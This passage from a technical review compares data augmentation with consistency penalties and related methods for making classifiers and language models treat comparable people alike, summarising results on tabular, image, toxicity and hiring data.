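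They ran a similar test on Compas, with ratios of 110% to 206% for augmentation and 129% to 222% for AntiDRO, and drew similar conclusions. They did not vary the ratio on Law School, Dutch or Oulad, so the explanation for augmentation's poor result on Dutch is untested. A run with one copy per person would be enough to check it.

Compas would also have been the most evenly matched of the main comparisons, because the two methods used similar amounts of antidote data, 149% and 185%. Li and colleagues show these results only as box plots, with no table of means. The plots group pairs of people by whether they differ in both race and sex, at least one, or neither. Pairs who differ in neither are used to check whether a method also reduces differences unrelated to the sensitive attributes. Li and colleagues conclude that antidote data mostly gave the fairest models across all five datasets, but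 they cite Bao and colleagues' warning that Compas is not an ideal dataset for demonstrating fairness.

### Older methods on the same test pairs

Each of the other methods in the comparison has its own way of finding comparable people. Projection removes the combination of features that best predicts the sensitive attribute and trains on the rest. SenSR trains on the worst altered version of each person, SenSeI penalises differences in output, and LCIFR penalises differences inside the model. Each cell again shows the mean gap for positive pairs, followed by ROC AUC, for the neural network.

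| Dataset | Projection | SenSR | SenSeI | LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32.38 / 87.42 | 28.68 / 86.01 | 27.92 / 86.42 | 32.51 / 87.35 |
| Law School | 2.04 / 85.89 | 2.58 / 84.49 | 7.01 / 84.59 | 2.63 / 74.53 |
| Dutch | 8.11 / 88.18 | 8.54 / 87.78 | 16.21 / 89.91 | 8.12 / 88.04 |
| Oulad | 4.76 / 65.42 | 4.96 / 65.58 | 5.53 / 64.14 | 4.13 / 65.21 |

AntiDRO had a smaller gap for positive pairs than all four methods on every dataset, but ordinary augmentation did not. On the Dutch dataset, projection, SenSR and LCIFR were all fairer than augmentation and had higher ROC AUC. On Oulad, LCIFR matched augmentation's gap for positive pairs, had a smaller gap for negative pairs (3.70 against 4.51) and ranked students slightly better. On Adult, augmentation led SenSeI by 1.9 points, which is too small a difference to be sure of with 193 pairs, but its ROC AUC was also 1.5 points higher.

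Projection was the least predictable method. With logistic regression on Adult, it lowered ROC AUC from 90.0 to 81.4 and widened the gap for negative pairs from 10.3 to 23.3 points. On Oulad, it raised ROC AUC from 63.0 to 65.2 and cut the gap for positive pairs from 8.4 to 5.3 points. Both Oulad results were better than augmentation's.

SenSeI is the closest of these methods to the gap penalty, but its results are hard to interpret. On Dutch, it barely changed the gap or ROC AUC compared with ordinary training, as a very weak penalty would. On Law School, it widened the gap by 30%. Li and colleagues mostly kept the older methods' original settings, adjusting some to prevent failures. When they varied the strength of SenSeI and LCIFR on Adult and Compas, the results differed greatly between runs. The Law School and Dutch figures each come from a single setting, so they do not show what a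 well-tuned penalty could achieve.

The test also favours antidote data over the older methods, because the test pairs meet the same thresholds as the antidote samples, whereas SenSR and SenSeI train against a different definition of similarity. This weakens the comparison with penalties, but not the one between augmentation and AntiDRO, which use the same samples. A cleaner experiment would compare adding the antidote samples to the data with applying an ordinary gap penalty to them. Li and colleagues did not run it, and AntiDRO is only a partial substitute because it penalises a signed difference in loss.

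### Graph penalties and changed labels

Zhao and Ng compared penalties more recently. They also used Adult, but measured fairness by how far each person's score is from the neighbourhood average. A distance above a set tolerance counts as a violation. At a tolerance of 0.005, someone with a score of 0.300 passes if the neighbourhood average is 0.304 but not if it is 0.306.

All the models were neural networks with one hidden layer, and none received the sensitive attributes as inputs. Zhao and Ng ran SenSR and SenSeI with the suggested default settings. For the graph penalties, they tried 13 values of λ and chose the one that brought the violation rate closest to SenSeI's.

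| Method | Balanced accuracy | Violations above 0.005 | Violations above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| iFlipper, setting 0.9 | 75.6% | 56.4% | 66.6% |
| iFlipper, setting 0.5 | 75.8% | 55.6% | 66.4% |
| iFlipper, setting 0.1 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| Laplacian penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Neighbourhood penalty, mean probability | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
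| Neighbourhood penalty, mean logit | 73.5% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

The graph penalties predicted about 2.5 points better than SenSeI at a similar violation rate, and they had far fewer violations at the stricter tolerance. Their lead may partly reflect the test, which uses the kind of graph they were trained on. The differences among the three graph penalties are tiny, and a lead of 0.2 points means little because Zhao and Ng used one fixed split of the data here and repeated runs with different seeds only on two small survival datasets.

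SenSR had the best balanced accuracy but left half of the people above the tolerance. Its ranking varies widely between studies. In Li, Wu and Su's tests of accurate fairness, it was the least accurate method by about 20 points, and in Li and colleagues' comparison it had the lowest ROC AUC of the neural networks on Adult. The settings probably affect these results as much as the method does.

iFlipper is the only pre-processing method in the table, but it does not add samples. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to change the labels of some training records so that similar people more often have the same label. If two borrowers with nearly identical finances have different recorded outcomes, for example, iFlipper may change one of them before ordinary training begins. The number of records stays the same, and so do everyone's features.

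Changing labels with iFlipper had little effect in this test, and the violation rate stayed between 54.7% and 56.4% across its three settings. One likely reason is that the network's scores can still differ by more than half a percentage point within a neighbourhood where the labels agree. A penalty acts on those differences directly. The result is weak evidence about augmentation, because augmentation keeps the original labels and adds people with other sensitive attributes.

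Differences can cancel in the neighbourhood average, so Zhao and Ng separately measured the average difference in score between people linked in the graph. On Adult, this difference fell only from 0.262 without a penalty to 0.197 at λ = 500, the strongest setting they tried.

On some datasets, a penalty reduced the gap without worsening predictions. Zhao and Ng checked which values of λ were Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other tested value gave both a smaller average difference between linked people and a better prediction. On Adult and Compas, training without a penalty was not Pareto-efficient, so at least one penalised model was at least as good on both measures. On a dataset of medical insurance charges, all 13 settings were efficient, and every reduction in the gap made the predictions worse. Whether a mild penalty worsens predictions therefore depends on the data, and a builder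 can find out by trying a few small values of λ.

Which penalty does better also depends on the data and the measure. Zhao and Ng measured how often a prediction stays the same when they change a person's race and gender in the data. On Adult, the Laplacian penalty made the largest gains at some settings. On Compas, the neighbourhood penalty did better across a wide range of λ. In predictions of salaries and insurance charges, the Laplacian penalty often reduced accuracy more.

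These results can't be combined with Li and colleagues' to rank augmentation against graph penalties. On Adult, augmentation beat SenSeI in one study and graph penalties beat it in the other, but the studies used different networks, inputs, definitions of comparable people and settings for SenSeI.

### Direct comparisons since 2023

Newer work tends to combine the two approaches instead of comparing them. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a family of methods that generate alternative versions of each person and then typically enforce similar outputs with an extra loss term. Kher and colleagues also do this, so their results can't be used to separate the effect of the added records from that of the penalty.

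Research on software testing uses more targeted augmentation. A tool searches for people whose prediction from a trained model changes with a protected attribute, and the developer retrains the model with those cases added. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) compares two such tools, ExpGA and LIMI, with a method that learns readable rules for where a model discriminates and can use them as guardrails. The comparison covers 20 neural networks trained on Adult or on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, but does not include a gap penalty as a baseline.

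The closest recent match for the missing experiment uses photographs instead of tables. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change features such as facial hair and jawline, so that a man's face looked like a woman's or the reverse. They either added the edited pictures to the training data or added a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions differed between the original and edited versions. The tasks were to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and smiles in LFW, another set of faces. In the table, a "changed prediction" means that the model put the original and edited versions of a picture in different classes.

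| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA changed predictions | LFW accuracy | LFW changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 90.9% | 18.1% |
| augmentation | 95.4% | 4.7% | 90.3% | 12.2% |
| penalty | 94.1% | 2.5% | 89.8% | 9.2% |
| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0% | 87.8% | 16.1% |

On CelebA, augmentation more than halved the number of changed predictions with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty reduced them by three quarters, but the model trained with it made over a quarter more errors than the one trained with augmentation. Both methods used the same image editor, so the difference can't be due to sample quality.

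For each method, Jung and colleagues picked the model with the fewest changed predictions on validation data, provided it kept at least 98% of the ordinary model's accuracy. This rule favours models that give up some accuracy for fairness. A weaker penalty might have matched augmentation's accuracy, but the table can't show whether it would still have been fairer. The test sets are also small, with 230 pairs for CelebA and 144 for LFW, because human annotators rejected most of the edited test pictures as unconvincing. The penalty's lead over augmentation is only about five pairs on CelebA and four on LFW.

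The penalty also slightly increased differences between the sexes. Jung and colleagues compared how often the model made a given prediction for men and for women with the same true label. On CelebA, the largest difference was 47.1 points with ordinary training, 51.0 with the penalty and 44.7 with augmentation. On LFW, the penalty raised it from 7.7 to 8.7, and augmentation barely changed it.

Jung and colleagues trace this to features such as hair length, which is strongly associated with sex but which the editor is supposed to leave unchanged. A model can give both versions of a face the same prediction and still rely on hair length. They prove that the remaining difference between the sexes can't exceed a limit set by how much the model's predictions depend on such features. In their experiments, training the penalised model to imitate an ordinary one reduced that dependence. Career breaks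 could cause the same problem in a bank's records if a generator changed an applicant's sex but not their career history.

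## Comparisons on text classifiers and language models

Researchers have compared augmentation and penalties directly on text, but not on tables of personal records. In 2018, Garg and colleagues trained some toxicity classifiers with augmentation and others with a penalty on logit gaps, generating the comparable comments for both by swapping identity words. They also tested masking identity words with a placeholder, a method they call blindness.

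The training data came from 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Garg and colleagues randomly divided 47 identity words into 35 for training and 12 for testing only. They trained a small neural network ten times with each method and averaged the results. They measured the gap as the change in predicted probability when they swapped identity words in comments of at most ten words. These comments came from another internet forum, where identity words are more common. They ran the same test on sentences built from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". The table gives the mean gap for the 35 training words.

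| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.061 |
| masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.082 | 0.024 |
| penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| penalty on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

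Augmentation narrowed the gap on non-toxic comments by only 9%, while even the weakest penalty halved it. On non-toxic templates, augmentation widened the gap by a quarter. It cut the gap on toxic comments by 36%, but equal scores are most often wrong for those comments.

A model can give two comments the same score and still misclassify both. The ordinary model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Masking gave both 0.61, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove two harmless comments instead of one. The penalty at λ = 5 gave both 0.14, and augmentation gave them 0.82 and 0.11. Identity words often appear in toxic comments, and the masked model learned to treat the placeholder as a sign of toxicity. It scored the placeholder alone at 0.54, while the penalised model scored single identity words at 0.12 on average.

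### Toxic comments that the penalty missed

ROC AUC on the Wikipedia test set was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. These similar scores could hide differences in accuracy, because most of the comments don't concern identity and ROC AUC ignores the classification threshold. Garg and colleagues therefore also evaluated the methods on just the comments containing an identity word, and classed every score above 0.5 as toxic. On these comments, methods that narrowed the gap recognised more of the non-toxic comments but missed more of the toxic ones.

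Error rates also differed between groups. The table shows the average difference between two identity words in the true positive rate (the share of toxic comments labeled toxic) and the true negative rate (the share of non-toxic comments labeled non-toxic).

| Training | Difference in true positive rate | Difference in true negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| masking | 0.114 | 0.039 |
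| augmentation | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| penalty, λ = 1 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| penalty, λ = 5 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

With a strong penalty, the classifier passed harmless comments about different groups at more equal rates, but it let through abuse of some groups more often than abuse of others. The weak penalty narrowed both differences, and it beat augmentation on both as well as on the gap for non-toxic comments. Someone who read only the rows for λ = 1 and λ = 5 would overestimate the drawbacks of using a penalty.

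Garg and colleagues compared the λ = 5 model with the ordinary one to find out why the penalty made the model miss toxic comments. Among toxic comments with identity words, the penalised model misclassified 83 that the ordinary model got right, and corrected 20 of the ordinary model's errors. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 comments, and none of the 20, had asymmetric pairs, meaning that swapping the identity word should change the prediction.

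Asymmetric pairs therefore account for about a third of the new errors. Without them, the penalised model would still have lost 56 comments and gained 20. One likely reason is that the ordinary model used identity words as evidence of toxicity, and some borderline comments scored below 0.5 without that evidence. Lowering the threshold might recover some of them but would also flag more harmless comments.

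### Why sparing toxic comments didn't protect asymmetric pairs

When Garg and colleagues penalised gaps only on non-toxic comments, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

The network represents a word with the same list of numbers, called an embedding, in every comment, and the penalty makes the embeddings of identity words similar. The network can then hardly distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight", even though the penalty was not applied to insults.

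Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, confirms this. It averaged 0.25 between pairs of identity words in the ordinary model and 0.87 in the model with λ = 5. When the same penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, the average was still 0.81.

In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) instead use GPT-2, an early language model, to select the pairs. They apply the penalty to a swap only if GPT-2 rates the new sentence as at least as likely as the original. For example, if a sentence links Muslims with terrorism, swapping in most other groups would make it less likely, so the method ignores those swaps. The filter deliberately uses the stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training text.

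The test used BERT, a larger model that represents each word differently depending on its sentence, and posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. F1, which combines precision and recall, is out of 100. The gap is measured in logits on neutral template sentences.

| Training | Gab F1 | Gab gap | Stormfront F1 | Stormfront gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
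| penalty on all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| penalty on likely swaps only | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

The filtered penalty roughly halved the gap without lowering F1, while Garg and colleagues' rule barely changed the gap and lowered F1. However, the filter is a rough guide to which swaps preserve meaning. Human annotators choosing the better of two swaps agreed with it 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On Gab, the filtered penalty cut the gap on stereotypical sentences from 2.22 to 0.75, and the unfiltered penalty cut it to 0.76. This suggests that the filtered penalty did not keep the scores of asymmetric pairs apart, even though it improved accuracy. The experiment did not include augmentation.

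### The replication at Carleton College

*Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, by Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College, repeats the 2018 experiment. The original forum comments were private, so the replication measured fairness on Civil Comments, a public set of comments with toxicity ratings. The table compares the two studies and gives the mean gap on non-toxic comments for each.

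| Training | Training words, original / replication | Held-out words, original / replication |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.140 / 0.064 | 0.091 / 0.175 |
| masking | 0 / 0 | 0.090 / 0.179 |
| augmentation | 0.127 / 0.024 | 0.087 / 0.126 |
| penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 / 0.034 | 0.078 / 0.141 |
| penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 / 0.038 | 0.084 / 0.104 |
| penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 / 0.020 | 0.076 / 0.035 |

The replication confirmed that a penalty narrows the gap and that the model then misses more toxic comments. It did not confirm that the penalty is far better than augmentation. On the training words, augmentation cut the gap by 62%, more than the penalty did at λ = 1. Augmentation also narrowed the gap on non-toxic templates, from 0.239 to 0.164, whereas the original study found that augmentation widened it.

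The number of copies probably explains much of this. Zeng and colleagues added all 34 possible versions of each comment, but the original paper does not specify how many it used. Suppose each comment contains one of the 35 words, and each word appears in equally many comments. With all 34 versions added, every comment appears once with every word, so the word no longer helps to predict the label. With one random version added per comment, half of the comments containing "gay" are still originals, and half of the difference in toxicity rates remains. When Zeng and colleagues tried one random version per comment, the gap fell only from 0.064 to 0.056, a reduction of 13%, which is close to the original paper's 9%.

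The replication also found that a strong penalty harmed performance much more. At λ = 5, the model's gap was small because it labelled most comments non-toxic. It gave all five sample sentences, from "Some people are gay" to "Some people are Christian", a score of about 0.06. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Civil Comments made this worse, because models trained on other data do badly on its comments about certain groups. They doubt that the penalty works well across datasets.

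### Identity words missing from the training list

In the original study, no method helped much with the 12 held-out words. The gap was 0.091 with ordinary training and 0.076 with the best method. Limiting the penalty to non-toxic comments raised it slightly, to 0.095. This fits the finding about embeddings, since drawing the embeddings of 35 words together doesn't directly change those of other words.

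Masking can widen the difference in scores when one of the words compared isn't on the list. "Christian" was held out of the list, which included "Jewish". The ordinary model scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" at 0.04, a difference of 0.24. After masking, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference nearly doubled.

The replication looks more encouraging, with the gap dropping from 0.175 to 0.035 at λ = 5. But a model that gives nearly every comment a low score will have a small gap on any word, listed or not, so the 28% reduction from augmentation is easier to trust, though smaller.

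A builder can also extend the list. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) did this at LinkedIn in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*. Starting from ten known pairs, such as "man" and "woman", their program searches for words with similar embeddings and keeps a new pair if the two words have enough neighbours in common. They then measured the gap on the extended list. On posts from Stormfront, training with the ten original pairs cut the gap from 0.067 to 0.057 with augmentation and to 0.047 with a penalty. Training with the extended list cut it to 0.031 with augmentation and to 0.012 with a penalty. Training with the original pairs helped somewhat with new words, but adding those words to the list helped far more. The extended list also contains doubtful pairs, such as "guy" and "wife", so a person should still check it.

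### A second direct comparison

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the two remedies on the Wikipedia comments and on Stormfront. For augmentation, they added copies with replaced, exchanged and masked identity words to the training data. One version of their penalty penalizes the logit gap between a comment and a copy with replaced words. The other also penalizes the gap between the comment and a masked copy. All the results below use the extended list.

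| Dataset | Training | Gap | Toxic or hateful posts caught | Harmless posts passed | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | ordinary | 0.0084 | 82.7% | 92.6% | 0.959 |
| Wikipedia | augmentation | 0.0045 | 85.2% | 91.4% | 0.957 |
| Wikipedia | penalty, replaced words | 0.0016 | 78.0% | 93.6% | 0.954 |
| Wikipedia | penalty, both gaps | 0.0008 | 73.3% | 94.6% | 0.949 |
| Stormfront | ordinary | 0.0671 | 83.7% | 66.5% | 0.828 |
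| Stormfront | augmentation | 0.0310 | 80.8% | 65.7% | 0.806 |
| Stormfront | penalty, replaced words | 0.0177 | 81.6% | 67.8% | 0.818 |
| Stormfront | penalty, both gaps | 0.0123 | 78.7% | 67.7% | 0.811 |

The penalty produced a smaller gap than augmentation on both datasets, but its drawbacks differed between them. On Wikipedia, the model trained with the stronger penalty missed 27% of toxic comments, compared with 17% for ordinary training and 15% for augmentation. Overall accuracy still rose from 91.7% to 92.5%, because most comments are harmless and the model passed more of those. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that no method harmed overall accuracy or ROC AUC, which is roughly true, but moderators using this model would still have more missed toxic comments to deal with.

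On Stormfront, the penalty on replaced words beat augmentation in every column. However, its 0.8-point lead in hateful posts caught is only two posts, since the percentages fit a test set with about 239 hateful posts.

In both direct comparisons, and in the λ = 5 result from Carleton, a penalty could bring the gap lower than augmentation did. The effect of augmentation varied, which seems to depend on how many copies the builder adds and which words are on the list. A strong penalty usually makes the classifier miss more abuse, and this doesn't show up in ROC AUC or overall accuracy.

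### Learning labels for altered text

A list of words can't solve augmentation's problem with asymmetric pairs. If the program turns "That's so gay" into "That's so straight" and copies the label, the model learns that the second sentence is toxic. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces label copying with a second classifier that predicts the label of each altered sentence. This classifier receives the original sentence, its label, the altered sentence and the main model's predictions for both sentences, so it only has to learn when a change reverses the label.

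They tested the idea on film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing. A text generator produced the altered sentences. People labelled 100 of them, the second classifier was trained on those and labelled another 900, and the main model was trained on all 1,000. For the last column in the table, the generator also concentrated on sentences whose labels were uncertain. The figures are error rates on reviews from sources that were not in the main model's training data.

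| Reviews | No added sentences | Copied labels | Learned labels | Learned labels, targeted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 9.2% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Yelp | 15.7% | 15.9% | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Amazon | 20.0% | 21.5% | 17.2% | 12.9% |

Adding data with copied labels was worse than adding none, even though the program reversed the label when it inserted a negation. Adding data with learned labels reduced the errors on all three sources.

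These experiments did not measure fairness, and the generator's changes often reversed a review's meaning, such as "great" to "supposed to be great". Swapping an identity word reverses a label less often, so copying the original label should do less harm there. The second classifier could also label kinds of change it was not trained on. When Balashankar and colleagues left sentences with changed quantifiers, such as "three" to "many", out of only the second classifier's training data, the main model's error rate on such sentences stayed at 1.8%. It rose to 13.0% only when they left them out of the main model's training data too. They did not test whether the second classifier would label identity swaps equally well without examples. They also warn that generated sentences with identity words may pick up negative labels from stereotypes, restoring the bias the extra data was meant to remove.

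### Language models trained on paired prompts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare fine-tuning a language model on demographic swaps with adding a consistency penalty on the same swaps, for hiring or for moderation. The closest is a Meta study of open-ended answers, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A language model sorted the pairs using a policy written with domain experts. Under that policy, the difference should not affect the answer in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, but should affect it in 379, such as requests for notable female filmmakers. Either approach is acceptable for the rest.

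They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, a separate reward model scored them, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely. In the baseline, the model trained on both versions of every prompt, but nothing in the objective linked the two. This resembles augmentation without label copying, because the answers to each version were scored separately and the two versions had no shared correct answer.

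Training on both versions did not make the model treat them alike. Of the methods compared, the baseline had the largest demographic difference in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest ratings for equal treatment in open-ended answers. The reward model was part of the cause. It gave an answer a bonus when the prompt was the one the answer was written for, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, which encourages the model to tailor its answers to each group. The reward model also scored identical answers about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white person or a man, but this constant preference has no effect because training compares only answers to the same prompt.

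Demir and colleagues then added four kinds of link between the paired prompts. Two of them show how much depends on what a penalty compares:

- **Word probabilities.** This penalty acts on the difference between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well in yes-or-no tests but much less well in open-ended answers, because small differences accumulate over a long text. Asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model listed general duties. For a female one, it added gender inclusion to most of them. The divergence was 0.007 between next-word predictions and 0.26 between the finished answers.
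- **Scores under the same prompt.** This method takes the answers written for the man, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt next to the answers written for her. It then does the reverse and penalises differences in the average score. Because both sets face the same prompt, the reward model's preference for one prompt cancels out. This method had the best ratings for open-ended answers, and its general answer quality was similar to the baseline's.

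All four links slowed the growth of unequal treatment, but none kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning, when it was also much less helpful. The three language models that provided the ratings agreed only modestly after correction for chance, so small differences between methods mean little.

Demir and colleagues also tried the best method on a mixture of prompts, applying the link only to pairs that should get the same answer. The same kind of restriction failed in the toxicity classifier, but here it partly worked. Answers to prompts where race or gender matters kept their quality, while the baseline's answers got worse. But the model gave fewer correct answers than the baseline to multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, and the demographic difference in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did in the baseline.

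### Averaging and masking in hiring

An alternative to retraining is to run the model twice for each person. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, had a language model rewrite each biography with the other gender and averaged the classifier's scores for the two versions. If the rewriting is accurate, the gap between a man's average score and his female counterpart's is zero.

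They fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals, using data in which one gender made up 95% of one occupation and 5% of the other. They then reversed the pattern in the test data. The table gives averages over the six models. Calibration error is the typical difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Method | ROC AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
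| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.378 | 0.506 |
| ordinary fine-tuning, averaged scores | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| fine-tuning on gender-balanced data | 0.945 | 0.078 |

Averaging ranked people as accurately as retraining on balanced data did, but it produced less accurate probabilities. The test exaggerates the benefit, because few real datasets are so skewed, and in even fewer does the skew reverse. In models without fine-tuning, averaging raised ROC AUC only from 0.762 to 0.792. Matton and colleagues name augmentation and penalties as the usual alternatives during training but test neither. Retraining on balanced data is not a test of augmentation, which would add a swapped copy of each biography.

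Swapping or masking names in hiring also shares a weakness with the flip test on tables, because other details can still reveal a candidate's demographic group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, varying only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Language models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details and favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept languages the same across 620 résumés, and models still recovered demographic information from the remaining prose at a rate of 0.757.

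A penalty or augmented data built only from name swaps would leave the influence of details such as hobbies in place. An audit that varies only names could miss this influence too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests fourteen models on pairs of candidates who differ only in their names, so a model that ignores names but reacts to hobbies would pass.

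## What each method requires from its user

Augmentation requires only control over the training records, while a gap penalty requires a training loss that the builder can edit. Some worst-case searches also require the model's score to change smoothly as a person's features change, which rules out many common models.

### Augmentation with different models

Augmentation with antidote data is model-agnostic, as Li and colleagues say, in that any classifier can train on the augmented data, but the size of the effect depends on the classifier. They also tried it on the Adult census data with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with questions such as "is income above $40,000?" and gives the same value to everyone who reaches the same end point. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table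 shows each result before and after augmentation.

| Model | Gap, positive pairs | Gap, negative pairs | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 31.75 → 24.72 (−22.1%) | 10.25 → 8.66 (−15.6%) | 90.04 → 89.72 |
| neural network | 33.21 → 26.05 (−21.6%) | 13.03 → 10.42 (−20.0%) | 88.18 → 87.95 |
| XGBoost | 10.29 → 8.89 (−13.6%) | 11.62 → 10.52 (−9.5%) | 92.63 → 92.57 |

With XGBoost, antidote data narrowed the gap for positive pairs by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.2 for the neural network. The upper quartile fell only slightly, from 15.47 to 15.27, so a quarter of the pairs still had a gap of more than 15 points. Chance could explain some of the 1.4 points because the test set has few positive pairs, but the result for negative pairs is more reliable.

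Without any remedy, XGBoost had a smaller gap on positive pairs than the network trained with AntiDRO (17.46), and it ranked people better. On negative pairs, the AntiDRO network had a much smaller gap (5.48) than XGBoost. A builder who is free to change models should therefore compare a few models without remedies before choosing a remedy.

Kumar and Rose found a similar dependence on the model in their study of deaths from heart failure. They gave small racial groups more influence in four ways: heavier weights, repeated records, new records blended from existing ones, and records generated by CTGAN, whose encoding of continuous features Li and colleagues also use. They trained three kinds of classifier on records from one of two medical centres and tested them on Stanford admissions from 2021 to 2024.

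No method consistently raised AUC within the racial groups. With a threshold of 50%, CTGAN raised the true positive rate for some groups by 4 to 13 points in the logistic regression and neural network trained at Stanford. It gave no such benefit when Kumar and Rose chose thresholds for accuracy. With those thresholds, heavier weights and repeated records helped the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, by up to 15 points for some groups. The study measured performance within groups, so its results can't be used to predict the comparable-pair gap, but they show that a result from one model or hospital shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

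### Penalties for tree models

A penalty on score gaps within fixed pairs of comparable people can work with boosted trees. Boosting fits each new tree using the slope of the loss with respect to each person's current score. If a man scores 0.9 and the woman paired with him scores 0.8, the penalty changes those slopes so that the next tree tends to lower his score and raise hers. The software must accept a custom loss, as XGBoost does.

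Searching for the worst comparable person is harder. SenSR and SenSeI follow the slope of the loss as a person's features change. A tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a dividing line, then jumps, so there is usually no slope to follow. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, therefore search only among people already in the training set. Their method, BuDRO, repeats four steps:

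1. It calculates the loss each training person's score would produce with either label.
2. For each person, it finds the training record with the highest loss under that person's label, after subtracting a charge for the distance between the two.
3. It adds that person's label and weight to the chosen record.
4. It fits one more tree to the reweighted records.

Suppose a man who repaid his loan scores 0.9, so his loss is 0.11. A woman at a squared distance of 0.1 from him scores 0.6, and another at a squared distance of 2 scores 0.3. With his label, "repaid", their losses are 0.51 and 1.20. If the program subtracts 0.5 per unit of squared distance, the three values become 0.11, 0.46 and 0.20, and it selects the first woman because hers is the largest. The program then trains the next tree on her features with the label "repaid", whatever her own outcome was.

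BuDRO is therefore a form of worst-case training, but it works by copying labels. It uses real people instead of generated ones and chooses them again before building each tree. The table gives Vargo and colleagues' results on Adult. The last two columns show how many people kept the same prediction when the program changed "husband" to "wife" and when it tried every combination of sex and race.

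| Model | Balanced accuracy | Husband/wife | Sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 84.4% | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| XGBoost after projection | 78.7% | 88.1% | 100% |
| XGBoost with reweighted groups | 78.4% | 85.3% | 94.9% |
| BuDRO | 81.5% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| SenSR (neural network) | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

BuDRO lost 2.9 points of balanced accuracy. It improved consistency for sex and race but barely changed the result of the husband/wife test. It did better on a German credit dataset, raising consistency under changes to a feature combining sex and marital status from 92.0% to 97.4% while losing 0.8 points. Reweighting groups made the husband/wife result much worse on Adult. Kumar and Rose recommend considering simple reweighting when the aim is balance between groups, but it may not suit someone who wants comparable people to get the same prediction.

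BuDRO can miss unfairness if the training set contains nobody similar enough to reveal it. Vargo and colleagues prove that this error shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. If people vary along five dimensions, halving the proven bound on the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. The researchers did not test augmentation with comparable samples, so their results do not show which remedy is better for trees.

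### Computing cost

Most of the extra work in augmentation comes before the predictive model is trained. Li and colleagues trained their generator for 500 passes through the data in batches of 4,096. On the Adult dataset, that is roughly 4,000 updates if each pass covers every person once. The builder can then reuse the generated records for every model and setting. Changing the definition of "comparable" usually requires retraining the generator, because the discriminator learned the old definition.

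A penalty adds computation to every training run. The table gives the approximate number of extra predictions per person in one pass through the data.

| Method | Extra predictions per person |
|---|---|
| augmentation at 45% | 0.45 |
| augmentation at 523% | 5.23 |
| gap penalty with one partner | 1 |
| AntiDRO with three antidote samples | 3 |
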